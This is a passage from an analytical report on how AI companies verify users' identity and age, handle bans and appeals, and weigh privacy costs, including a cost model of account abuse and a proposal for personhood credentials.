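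The United States doesn't appear to have a general duty of this kind either. Its sanctions restrict what American companies can provide to certain people and countries, and those against Russia cover some cloud services. Sanctions give an AI company good reason to screen its customers, but the company chooses how. They are probably much of the reason Iran and North Korea are unsupported. OpenAI and Anthropic went further than the law requires by excluding China as a whole, and Anthropic's ownership rule was also its own decision.

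In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies that rent out computing infrastructure, and their resellers, to run customer identification programs, which the Bureau of Industry and Security compared to know-your-customer rules in other industries. They would have to verify their foreign customers and identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer, according to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Providers would have had to ask American customers too, because they can't otherwise tell which customers are foreign.

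The proposal concerned rented computing power, so it would have applied to Amazon's cloud but probably not to a ChatGPT subscription. It rested on presidential orders from January 2021 and October 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024). President Trump revoked the second order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025.

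The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a newer bill numbered H.R. 8283, would have the State Department publish a list of foreign actors that copy American models. It would also authorize sanctions against them and against networks that supply fraudulent accounts. AI companies could share information with the government voluntarily, but the bill wouldn't require them to identify anyone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 in April. The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), shows no vote by the full House.

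The bill would also give companies' rules legal force. In the version introduced in April, copying a model's abilities counts as an attack if the copier gets around the owner's identity checks or geographic restrictions, or breaks terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but calls this definition too broad because it relies so heavily on terms of service. The objection is serious, because a startup in Paris that trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could in principle end up on the same public list as a Chinese lab. An AI company could also change what counts as an attack under federal law by rewriting its terms.

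## How do companies work out whether a user is an adult?

Age assurance means establishing whether a user is an adult, either by estimating their age or by checking a document. OpenAI uses both methods. Its software now estimates the age group of nearly everyone on ChatGPT's consumer plans from information the company already has. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor can correct the mistake with a selfie or an ID, so OpenAI needs documents from only some users.

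### The estimate

OpenAI launched age prediction on January 20, 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) named four signals: how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user gave. By late November, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed the general topics a user talks about. Each signal is weak evidence alone, and even two together can be ambiguous. An account that is inactive during school hours and mostly asks about chemistry could belong to a pupil or a chemistry teacher. OpenAI hasn't explained how its model weighs the signals.

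OpenAI puts users who give an age between 13 and 17 into the teen version. It can also put someone who claims to be 30 there if their behavior suggests they are under 18. When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it defaults to the safer teen version. Its estimates can change, so an adult may lose the full version after using it for months.

The teen version, which OpenAI relaunched as ChatGPT for Teens in August, reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. It also avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings, according to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026). The account stays open and shows no ads. Parents who link their own account can manage some settings but can't read the conversations.

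### Correcting a mistake

When a new age estimate moves an adult into the teen version, OpenAI sends an email and shows a prompt in ChatGPT. The user can then verify their age through Persona, which also runs OpenAI's identity checks. Persona asks for a live selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country.

If Persona asks only for a selfie, its software must estimate the person's age from their face, which is harder than matching a face to a passport photo. If these estimates were often wrong by three years, a cut-off at 18 would let through many 16-year-olds. A cut-off at 21 would stop most of them, but many 19-year-olds would have to show an ID instead. OpenAI's help pages don't give Persona's cut-off.

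Users may cover the ID number before they photograph the document, and OpenAI says Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI may receive the user's date of birth as well as confirmation that they are an adult. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. People who don't want software to judge their age from their habits can therefore show their face or ID instead, if that option is available to them. If it isn't, they can email OpenAI an objection.

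### How often is the estimate wrong?

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an error rate for its age classifier. The best figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, as summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would put about 12 million minors in the adult version.

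The Journal's figure doesn't show how many adults the system misclassified as minors, but many complained that it had. PiunikaWeb (2025) described free and paying users receiving unexpected requests for ID in November 2025, before the official launch. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported more complaints after the launch.

If the system wrongly flagged 2% of a billion adults, it would restrict 20 million adults, more than the population of the Netherlands. It would also correctly flag 88 million minors, so more than four in five flags would be right. That share is much higher than the abuse detector's in the earlier example, because minors are far more common than abusers.

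*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, suggests that the system can miss obvious cases. The institute, part of the children's media organization Common Sense Media, registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The testers were adults, so their habits may not have looked like a teenager's, and OpenAI's model may need weeks of activity. But a user's statement that they are 13 is much better evidence of their age than the time of day they use the chatbot.

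Correctly identifying a teenager also protects them only as far as the teen version is safe. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. After the launch, the chatbot still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer young people to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies whose products it reviews, and says they have no influence over its results.

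### The ID prompts of June 2026

OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly why it asked some ChatGPT users for an ID and a live selfie video in June 2026.

Age is the most likely explanation for the prompts, as Huxiu assumed. Seven months earlier, users had reported similar prompts telling them that OpenAI thought they were underage. The evidence for a wider rollout of identity checks is weaker. Wallstreetcn relied on one developer's screenshot and a recent update to OpenAI's help page about identity checks. It also claimed that OpenAI introduced age prediction without an announcement, but OpenAI published one the same day.

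That help page still leaves some doubt, because it doesn't mention age. Some ID requests may come from sanctions screening. Biometric Update reported that OpenAI had used Persona to compare new users with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists, with the option of further checks. A prompt from that process could look much like an age check.

As of late November, an adult whom OpenAI had mistaken for a minor could usually ignore the request to verify their age and keep using ChatGPT with teen protections, but OpenAI makes no exceptions to its identity checks.

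### Lawsuits and adult content

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to 404 Media, they allege that ChatGPT helped him write a first draft of his suicide note and urged him not to confide in adults. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that it would put teenagers' safety "ahead of privacy and freedom" when they conflict. Panzer counted seven lawsuits over psychological harm from ChatGPT in 2025 (*OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, 2026). In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed the company about user safety, days after it filed to sell shares to the public (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

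OpenAI also had customers who wanted fewer restrictions. *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) pointed out that in the same month the Raines blamed ChatGPT's warmth for their son's death, users complained that GPT-5 was too cold. If OpenAI can separate adults from minors, it can give each group a different chatbot.

OpenAI also planned to let adults generate erotic text. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), linked the January launch of age prediction to these preparations. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they expected minors to get around the age checks. In March the company postponed it indefinitely. An age estimate that misclassifies 12% of minors as adults is easier to defend as an extra safeguard than as the means of keeping minors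 out of an erotica service.

### What other companies do

OpenAI's rivals have chosen different age limits, and the limit affects how much harm a wrong guess does.

| Company | Minors | How it judges age |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Teen version from age 13 | Stated age, behavior, then Persona |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | Not allowed on Claude's consumer service | Users confirm they are 18, and software looks for signs in conversations that they aren't |
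| Google, 2025 | Allowed on Gemini, with a parent's supervision for children under 13 | Account age, with estimates for US users based on searches and YouTube viewing |
| Meta, January 2026 | Assistant allowed from 13, but chats with AI characters paused for teenagers | Stated age and behavior |
| xAI, 2025 | Allowed from 13 with a parent's permission | Mainly stated age |
| Character.AI, November 2025 | No open-ended chat | Its own age model, then outside checks, including Persona |

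Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, made the sharpest change when it stopped open-ended chat for under-18s in late November 2025, though it let them keep making videos and stories. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with one of its chatbots, had sued the company.

OpenAI can act on a weak suspicion that a user is a minor because that user keeps a working chatbot. Anthropic closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors, so it needs better evidence and a good way for users to appeal. Its July 2026 privacy policy allows it to ask for documents to check age as well as identity, as SC Media reported. Huxiu noted that the policy's wording was broader than OpenAI's.

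Google has the most data for estimating a user's age. Gemini runs on ordinary Google accounts, many of which hold years of searches and videos, while a new ChatGPT account has almost no history. Biometric Update compared OpenAI's approach to the one Google already used on YouTube.

### Which laws apply to chatbots?

Huxiu was only partly right to present the checks as a response to laws in Britain, the EU and more than 25 US states, because lawmakers wrote most of those laws for pornography sites and social media.

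| Law | Does it cover chatbots? | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | Some, such as those that can produce pornography, search the web or let users share content with each other | "Highly effective" age checks for pornography, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue |
| EU Digital Services Act | Its child-safety duty is for platforms that publish users' posts, so a private chat fits poorly | Protection in proportion to the risk |
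| Italy's 2025 AI law | Yes | A parent's consent for children under 14 |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Yes, if they act as companions | Break reminders and limits on sexual content for users the company knows are minors, but no age check |
| California's AB 1043, due in January 2027 | Yes, as apps | Devices ask for the user's age at setup and pass an age range to apps |

The UK law would therefore matter much more to OpenAI if it launched an erotica service. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the act's rules on illegal content to all chatbots, which is separate from checking ages.

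Italy is the clearest case of a compulsory check. Its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for several weeks in 2023, partly because OpenAI didn't check ages. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* explains that the company deactivates Italian accounts if their owners miss a verification deadline. The owners can regain access by passing a check run by Stripe, a payments company. But this check doesn't change the age group ChatGPT has assigned them, so an adult wrongly placed in the teen version has to pass a second check with Persona to leave it.

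Florida's attorney general has asked a court to restrict minors' access to ChatGPT. *Age Verification Florida* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face recognition, found no ruling as of October 3 and no Florida law requiring chatbots to check ages.

### A different aim from stopping abuse

An age check and an abuse check may use the same vendor, passport and selfie, but they protect different people. OpenAI checks ages to protect users from its product, and it checks developers' identities to protect other people from abuse by those developers. An age check would not necessarily have stopped the scammers in Cambodia, who were presumably adults and could have passed it honestly.

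The two checks also need different information. To apply its teen rules, OpenAI only needs to know whether Ana is over 18. It doesn't need her name, and Persona can delete her passport photo afterwards. But if OpenAI wants to stop her from opening a second account after a ban, someone has to keep a record that identifies her. A company that kept age-check data to look for banned users would break the promise that persuaded many people to take part.

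### Do adults have to prove their age to speak freely?

The main objection to these systems is that adults have to hand over personal data to discuss lawful subjects. People ask chatbots about their health, sexuality and worst fears, often because they can do so anonymously. TechRadar quoted one user who wrote, "Great way to force people to upload selfies." Another threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

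OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in September 2025 that asking for ID compromises adults' privacy, but argued that protecting teenagers was worth it. The company can add that most adults are never asked and that those who are can usually decline. The obvious alternatives, applying teen rules to everyone or requiring ID from everyone, are also unattractive.

This is a good reply for an adult who wants help with a spreadsheet, but a weaker one for a novelist whose violent scene falls under the teen limits. It doesn't work in Italy, where people who decline the age check can lose their accounts. It also depends on how many adults OpenAI mistakes for minors, a number only OpenAI can supply.

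Under California's planned device-based system, most adults would not need to take a selfie. A parent would enter a child's age once, when setting up the phone, and ChatGPT would receive only an age range. But a 15-year-old who sets up their own phone could still claim to be 30.

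## How well do the controls work, and what do they cost honest users?

There is no published error rate for OpenAI's age estimates. AI companies also publish almost nothing on how much abuse their controls prevent, though they release a few figures on how many accounts they ban, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. The harm to honest users is somewhat easier to see, because people who lose access often complain in public.

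### What would count as evidence?

A company could estimate how much abuse a control prevents by applying it to a random half of its new users and comparing the two groups, but no AI company appears to have published such an experiment.

A count of bans is much easier to supply. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This was nearly eight times the 1.45 million reported for the second half of 2025 in the January edition of the same page. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave 690,000 for the first half of 2025, and its *Platform Security* (2025) gave 1.1 million for the second half of 2024.

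As with OpenAI's weekly action against copiers, a higher number doesn't by itself show that detection improved. Part of the jump may come from Anthropic changing what it counts. The two older pages mention only violations of the usage policy, while the 2026 editions add violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions.

A high ban count can even be a sign of failure. Suppose an operator runs one bot all year and opens a new account whenever the company bans the old one. If the company takes a day to catch each account, it will record 365 bans and stop almost nothing. If it made signing up so hard that the operator gave up, it would record no bans.

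OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* has figures on child safety reports and government requests, but none on bans or appeals. Its threat reports describe individual cases. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarized a batch from February that included accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister. These cases show that OpenAI catches some serious abusers, but not what share, since it can't report on an operation it missed.

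The market price of fake accounts is better evidence, because sellers have no reason to make an AI company's controls look effective. The most detailed price data come from other kinds of platform. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to receive the text message that verifies a fake account. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 for a Japanese phone number and $3.24 for an Australian one, but $0.26 for an American number and $0.10 for a British one.

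The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules. This supports the idea that ID requirements raise an operator's costs, although the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of SIM card prices. A company gains little from Japan's rules if it accepts British numbers too, because operators will buy the cheapest number that works.

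When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used virtual numbers or physical SIM cards. OpenAI refuses internet-based numbers, so abusers there probably need numbers from physical SIM cards, but only to get a first API key.

Independent tests would be better still. Outsiders have tested what resellers sell and how ChatGPT estimates ages, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the ID checks at OpenAI or Anthropic. A researcher could hire people to try to pass the checks with borrowed or forged documents, but would need the companies' permission and legal advice.

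### What does an account cost an abuser?

A simple calculation shows how the controls work together. Suppose an account costs *c* dollars to open and the company bans it after *n* exchanges with the model. Each exchange then costs the operator *c*/*n*, plus the company's usage charges. The numbers below are illustrative, though 670 was the average number of exchanges per account in the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026.

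| Cost per thousand exchanges | Account survives 670 exchanges | Account survives 67 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Account costs $5 | About $7.50 | About $75 |
| Account costs $50 | About $75 | About $750 |

An ID check raises *c*, because the operator has to find a willing person or a convincing fake for every account. Detection lowers *n*. In this example, making accounts ten times as expensive has the same effect as catching them ten times as quickly, and doing both multiplies the cost by 100. But the two interact, because an operator who has paid $50 for an account will probably use it more carefully to make it last.

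The effect depends on how much the abuser needs. Someone who wants 800,000 answers to train a model would pay between about $6,000 and $600,000. A hacker who needs one working exploit would pay for a single account, which costs $5 or $50. Faster bans wouldn't raise the hacker's cost, which is one reason companies vet people before giving them access to their strongest security models.

Under the model, an ID check might also burden abusers more than honest users, because Ana shows her passport once and may keep her account for years, while an operator who loses accounts every few days has to find a new identity each time. But this advantage disappears if the company bans Ana by mistake. The operator can hire another person, but Ana has only one identity, and OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization.

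### Fakes, rented identities and other providers

An ID check can't raise the price of an account much above the cost of the cheapest way to pass or avoid it. Forgery is one way to pass. *Agentic AI Microservice Framework for Deepfake and Document Fraud Detection* (2024) describes face-swapping tools that get past traditional liveness checks, and AI-generated ID cards that are hard to catch by comparing them with a template.

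*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) also pointed out that NIST's guidance suggested asking people on video to move their heads, and that AI-generated faces could increasingly copy such movements. Persona's request that a ChatGPT user turn and blink is a test of this kind. Both the defenses and the fakes have presumably improved since 2024, but there are no public figures on how many fakes get through.

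Abusers can avoid that contest by using a real person's identity. Adler and colleagues cite a trade in photos of people holding up their passports, and some sellers offer accounts that have already passed a check. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes a Chinese-language wholesaler of TikTok accounts that listed "real-name verified" accounts as a category and promised automatic delivery at any hour. The advertisement doesn't prove that the accounts worked. But if sellers can supply verified TikTok accounts in bulk, they could probably supply verified accounts for an AI service if enough customers wanted them.

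Abusers can also go elsewhere. When Anthropic introduced its checks, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicted that some users might move to a provider that didn't ask for ID or run a model themselves. The reported move by Chinese developers from Claude and ChatGPT to Gemini fits the first prediction. Such moves could lower a company's own abuse figures without reducing abuse overall.

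People can run downloadable models without an account, so access controls matter most for capabilities that the best of those models lack. An abuser who doesn't need those capabilities can avoid the controls by using a downloadable model.

### Refused after passing

In August 2025, a developer who signed as Mike L published a forum post titled *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*. The developer, a long-standing customer in OpenAI's highest usage tier, reported that Persona had confirmed that the identity check succeeded, but OpenAI still denied access, gave no reason and didn't allow another attempt.

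Passing a check is only one part of eligibility at OpenAI, so this outcome was consistent with its rules. But OpenAI could tell an applicant whether the problem was the document, the country or the organization without revealing how it detects fraud.

Outsourcing makes such problems harder to fix. In the thread *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a user whose check had failed contacted Persona, which told them to ask the company that had requested it. OpenAI's support chat had not answered for days. Another user, building a startup alone, worried that an unexplained ban could cut off paying customers on "some arbitrary Tuesday" and had started preparing alternatives to OpenAI. Such preparation takes time and money even if OpenAI never bans the developer.

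### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic reports that it received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed. The campaign group No AI Lockout reproduces Anthropic's figures of 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, about 3%, for the second half of 2025.

Anthropic reversed 11% of the bans that people appealed, but the share of all its bans that were mistakes is probably lower. There was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and someone who runs thousands of bots has little reason to appeal each ban. If 11% of all bans were mistakes, Anthropic would have shut out 1.2 million honest users in six months. The real number is probably well below that but above the 42,000 bans it reversed, because some honest people never appeal and Anthropic will have rejected some valid appeals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%,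 which could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake or that it reviewed appeals more generously.

OpenAI's customers have described their bans on its developer forum:

- In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25*, a user who relied on ChatGPT and Codex for daily study had appealed and was still waiting for an answer. Other users were reporting bans from the same days in June 2026.
- The author of *Account Deactivated* lost an account on July 9, 2026, along with more than 30 custom versions of ChatGPT and over 15 agents. OpenAI rejected the appeal without explanation.
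- In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a developer in the UK suspected that people using their apps from restricted regions had triggered the ban. The developer had paid $200 for ChatGPT Pro on March 4, 2026.

Each post gives only one side, and someone OpenAI banned for good reason could write something similar. But the last case is plausible because OpenAI holds a developer responsible for API traffic even when neither of them can identify the people sending it.

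Mistakes can also hurt the people the companies most want to help. The security researcher whom OpenAI wrongly banned for reverse engineering spent 11 days without an account, though an attacker with spare accounts could have kept working after the same ban.

A good appeals process reduces the harm from wrongful bans. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, banned users can log in to reach the appeal form. Users on its consumer plans who were banned for breaking the usage policy can also export their data, so someone banned by mistake can at least keep their conversations.

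Both companies, though, judge appeals against their own bans. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body that hears EU users' disputes about suspended social media accounts under the EU's Digital Services Act. The body covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbots. The act also applies to only parts of chatbot services. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, published under the act, covers ChatGPT Search, and Anthropic reports only on certain features of Claude.ai.

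### Who can't show the right document?

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to a figure that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may find it especially hard to get one or keep it valid.

Anthropic also excludes some people who do have identity documents. It refuses mobile driver's licenses, expired or damaged documents, and the temporary paper IDs that some authorities issue while a person waits for a new card. Most people with a passport will have no trouble with these rules. But a flagged Claude user whose license has just expired may need weeks to get a replacement, and may not have that long.

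People in unsupported countries are worse off, because even a valid identity document won't make them eligible. The companies exclude whole populations partly to keep out a small number of hackers and intelligence officers, who are also the people most able to rent an identity abroad.

### What happens to the passport photo?

Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told a researcher in February 2026 that OpenAI's policy was to keep data from organization checks for one year, and that Persona let no customer keep data for more than three. OpenAI's help page on these checks doesn't give a retention period. Song said Persona schedules deletion of age-check data immediately; OpenAI's page allows up to seven days. Anthropic hasn't published a retention period for its ID checks.

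Governments can demand identity data for as long as it exists. Anthropic promises not to share verification data beyond its fraud prevention partners, except when valid legal process requires it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for data other than content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. It doesn't publish how many of these concerned ID records. If a user has completed an ID check, a request for their account details could lead investigators to a passport, when it might otherwise produce only an email address and a network address.

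Song gave these answers during a controversy about what Persona does with people's data. On February 16, 2026, three researchers reported finding 2,456 files of readable Persona code on a public website. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) reported that the code described 269 possible checks. Some compared faces with watchlists, and others searched for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. The researchers also found a server called "openai-watchlistdb" running since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI announced ID checks for developers.

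Some readers concluded that Persona was reporting ChatGPT users to the US government. Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI’s KYC Partner Persona Faces Allegations of Sharing User Crypto Data* described claims that Persona sent user data, including cryptocurrency wallet addresses, to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit.

Persona denied this. Its security director said in *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026) that the files came from a test site with no customer data, and that every visitor's browser already downloads the same code in a less readable form. He admitted that Persona had lacked a clear policy on such files and said it would now block them everywhere.

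One of the researchers published a long email exchange with Song in *the watchers, pt. 2* (celeste, 2026). Song wrote that the code covers every feature Persona offers, and that customers choose which ones to use. He said OpenAI's server only compared names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists, and that it stored nothing and didn't process faces. He also said Persona sent no OpenAI data to FinCEN or its Canadian counterpart.

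The code shows that Persona's software can help banks file reports with FinCEN, but not that anyone used it to report OpenAI's users. Song's explanation is plausible, since software companies often ship one program with features that many customers never turn on. But celeste couldn't verify it from outside, and counted nine of 18 questions as unanswered. These included what makes a selfie "suspicious" and how often the liveness check wrongly labels someone high risk. Song also hadn't said whether police can get data about people who fail screening.

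Song disclosed that more than 99% of matches on Persona's lists of sanctioned people and politicians are false, and that 20 entries cause over 40% of the false matches. These figures cover all of Persona's customers, not OpenAI in particular. But a person who shares a name and birth date with someone on a sanctions list could hold a real passport, pass the face check and still be refused. This is one possible explanation for Mike L's refusal, though nobody has shown that it happened to him.

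The clearest example of harm comes from the chat platform Discord, which disclosed in October 2025 that attackers had accessed government IDs belonging to about 70,000 users. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Discord blamed a breach at 5CA, an outside contractor. An outside researcher claimed that the attackers had more than 2.1 million photos, according to Cyber Daily.

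Discord said the contractor had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Reviewers often need to see the document, so deleting it immediately makes mistakes harder to correct, but keeping it leaves it open to theft. Anthropic's staff view images on Persona's platform without copying them, which reduces the number of places where the images could leak. But Persona may then hold documents from many companies' users, which would make it an attractive target.

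### Could people prove less?

A company can stop one person from opening 1,000 accounts by checking that each account belongs to a different person, which doesn't necessarily require knowing who they are. Adler and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed a tool for this called a personhood credential.

An issuer, such as a government, first checks that Ana is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It might do this in person or by looking at a document. Ana then stores the credential on her phone. In one possible design, it contains a secret number, *s*, and the phone calculates a separate pseudonym for each service:

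*P* = *F*(*s*, name of the service)

*F* is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The phone sends *P* to OpenAI with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that *P* comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. OpenAI sees the same pseudonym each time, so it can limit Ana to one account and stop her from returning after a ban. Anthropic would see a different pseudonym, and the two companies couldn't tell that both belonged to Ana even if they and the issuer compared records.

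Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single issuer controls who can go online. Each person could then get several credentials, but only up to a limit. With five issuers, an operator who wanted 24,000 accounts would need at least 4,800 people. The credentials would raise *c* in the cost model without giving an AI company anyone's passport. A similar credential could prove that a user is over 18 without revealing their name or birth date.

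Under the proposal, people could still sell or lend their credentials, just as they can rent out their faces. Adler and colleagues suggest expiry dates and regular checks that the original holder still has the credential, but these add work for honest people too. Issuers that replace lost credentials too readily let people collect extra ones, while overly strict rules may leave someone who loses a phone without access to important services.

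The credentials also wouldn't automatically help people without documents, since a government might accept only its own IDs as proof. A hostile government could refuse to give credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. The system depends on AI being unable to break its cryptography, an assumption Adler and colleagues made in 2024.

Adoption is another obstacle. Worldcoin, the largest related system Adler and colleagues list, announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, equal to about 0.5% of OpenAI's current weekly users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded the company that developed Worldcoin. Adler and colleagues mention this connection and say their paper doesn't endorse Worldcoin or any other system.

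Personhood credentials are attractive because they protect privacy, but that privacy also makes them less useful to AI companies. A credential wouldn't reveal whether Ana works in security, lives in a supported country or appears on a sanctions list, so it couldn't replace the checks for restricted models. Credentials would also make it harder for companies to warn each other about banned users. If OpenAI banned someone for copying its models, that person would have a different pseudonym at Google, and Google couldn't see the connection to the ban.

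## How far have the companies converged, and why?

Someone who loses a ChatGPT account can open a Gemini account the same afternoon, so the effect of one company's controls depends partly on what the others do. The end of anonymous AI, which Huxiu announced in a 2026 headline about ID requests at OpenAI and Anthropic, would require the whole industry to have moved in the same direction, and evidence from two companies can't establish that.

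Almost any two online services look alike if the comparison is loose enough, since both will have passwords, terms of use and a way to ban people. "Convergence" is only a useful claim if evidence could prove it wrong. It can be split into four claims:

- The companies use similar mechanisms. This is false if one asks for a passport where another asks only for an email address.
- Similar events trigger the checks. This is false if one company checks everyone who wants a product and another checks only suspects.
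- The companies give similar reasons, which are specific enough that a company could have given different ones.
- The differences have shrunk over time. This is false if old gaps stay open or new ones appear.

### Nine developers compared

The dates below show when a rule began or when a source described it. "Unclear" means that public information doesn't settle the question, so the company may still have a rule.

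| Developer | ID checks | Business checks | Age assurance | Vetted access | Ownership or regional limits | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some API customers (April 2025), some ChatGPT users (July 2026) | For some products (2026) | Estimate from behavior, then selfie or ID (January 2026) | Security work (February 2026) | Country list, with API traffic blocked elsewhere (July 2024) | Misuse by a few developers (April 2025) |
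| Anthropic | Some Claude users (April 2026) | On its help page by August 2026 | Adults only, with software looking for signs of minors (December 2025) | Selected partners (April 2026), applications (November 2026) | Country list and ownership rule (September 2025) | Fraud and abuse (April 2026), foreign state pressure on customers (September 2025) |
| Google | Unclear | Unclear | Estimate from searches and YouTube viewing in the US (2025) | Security model on request (April 2025), Gemini 4 Carbon for selected users (October 2026) | Country list for the Gemini API (2025) | Unclear |
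| Microsoft (Azure) | Unclear | Registration for some models (August 2025) | Unclear | Application to loosen content filters (2025) | Kept serving eligible Chinese businesses (July 2024) | Responsible use (2025) |
| Meta | None to run a downloaded Llama model (April 2025) | None to run a downloaded Llama model (April 2025) | Stated age and behavior (January 2026) | Not possible for downloaded models | Llama 4 license excludes developers based in the EU (April 2025) | Unclear |
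| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Mainly stated age (2025) | Raised as a possibility (2025) | Unclear | Misuse of future models (2025) |
| Mistral | None to run the downloadable Large 3 (December 2025) | None to run Large 3 (December 2025) | Unclear | Not possible for downloaded models | None in Large 3's license (December 2025) | Unclear |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba | Real identity, for example through a phone number, for services in China (January 2023), none to run downloaded models (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Not possible for downloaded models | Unclear | Chinese law (January 2023) |

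The table probably exaggerates how far OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the rest, because those two publish the most. A company that checked its customers strictly and said nothing about it would look lax. Google may also need fewer visible checks, because the accounts people use for Gemini often already have a phone number, a payment card and years of activity.

### Do the four claims hold?

OpenAI and Anthropic use similar mechanisms. Both use Persona to check people's physical IDs, both have added business checks, and both offer vetted customers a model that refuses fewer requests. The industry as a whole has not converged. Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba have published models that people can run without an account. Meta's license excludes EU developers from using Llama 4, but this depends on people obeying the license.

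OpenAI has taken both approaches. In April 2025 it announced ID checks for developers, and in August it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Those models were weaker than the ones that required an ID check, so the two decisions are consistent if OpenAI restricts access according to how dangerous it thinks a model is.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in what triggers an identity check than in how they carry it out. OpenAI checks developers who ask for a particular product, while Anthropic told journalists that it was checking accounts it had flagged. A customer with a clean record was therefore much more likely to be asked for ID at OpenAI, even though Anthropic's written rules are broader. They also respond differently to suspected minors. Only their security programs have clearly similar triggers, because customers apply to both.

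The companies' stated reasons, preventing abuse and complying with the law, look similar mainly because they are broad enough for any company to give. Forrester suggested several narrower motives for OpenAI's developer check, including better enforcement of rate limits and tying each developer to one client organization. OpenAI hadn't given the second reason, but its 2026 rule that an individual can verify only one account or organization would have that effect. OpenAI and Anthropic give closely matching arguments on the more specific issue of copying, which both describe as a threat to national security. They differ on ownership, since OpenAI doesn't appear to have adopted a rule based on Anthropic's argument about state pressure on Chinese-owned customers.

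Some of the gaps between the two companies have become much shorter:

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking some customers for identity documents | April 2025 | April 2026 | About 12 months |
| Limiting access to security capabilities | February 2026 | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Accusing Chinese developers of copying | February 12, 2026 | February 23, 2026 | 11 days |
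| Reporting new defenses for hidden reasoning | November 20, 2026 | October 12, 2026 | 39 days |
| Barring customers because of who owns them | No comparable rule known | September 2025 | Still open after 15 months |

Five rows are too few to establish a trend, and a different selection could show a less clear pattern. The security programs are better evidence of convergence, because OpenAI tightened access while Anthropic widened it. OpenAI first let individuals verify themselves, then required hardware keys and closed its higher tier to new individual applicants. Anthropic started with a handful of organizations it had chosen and later accepted applications.

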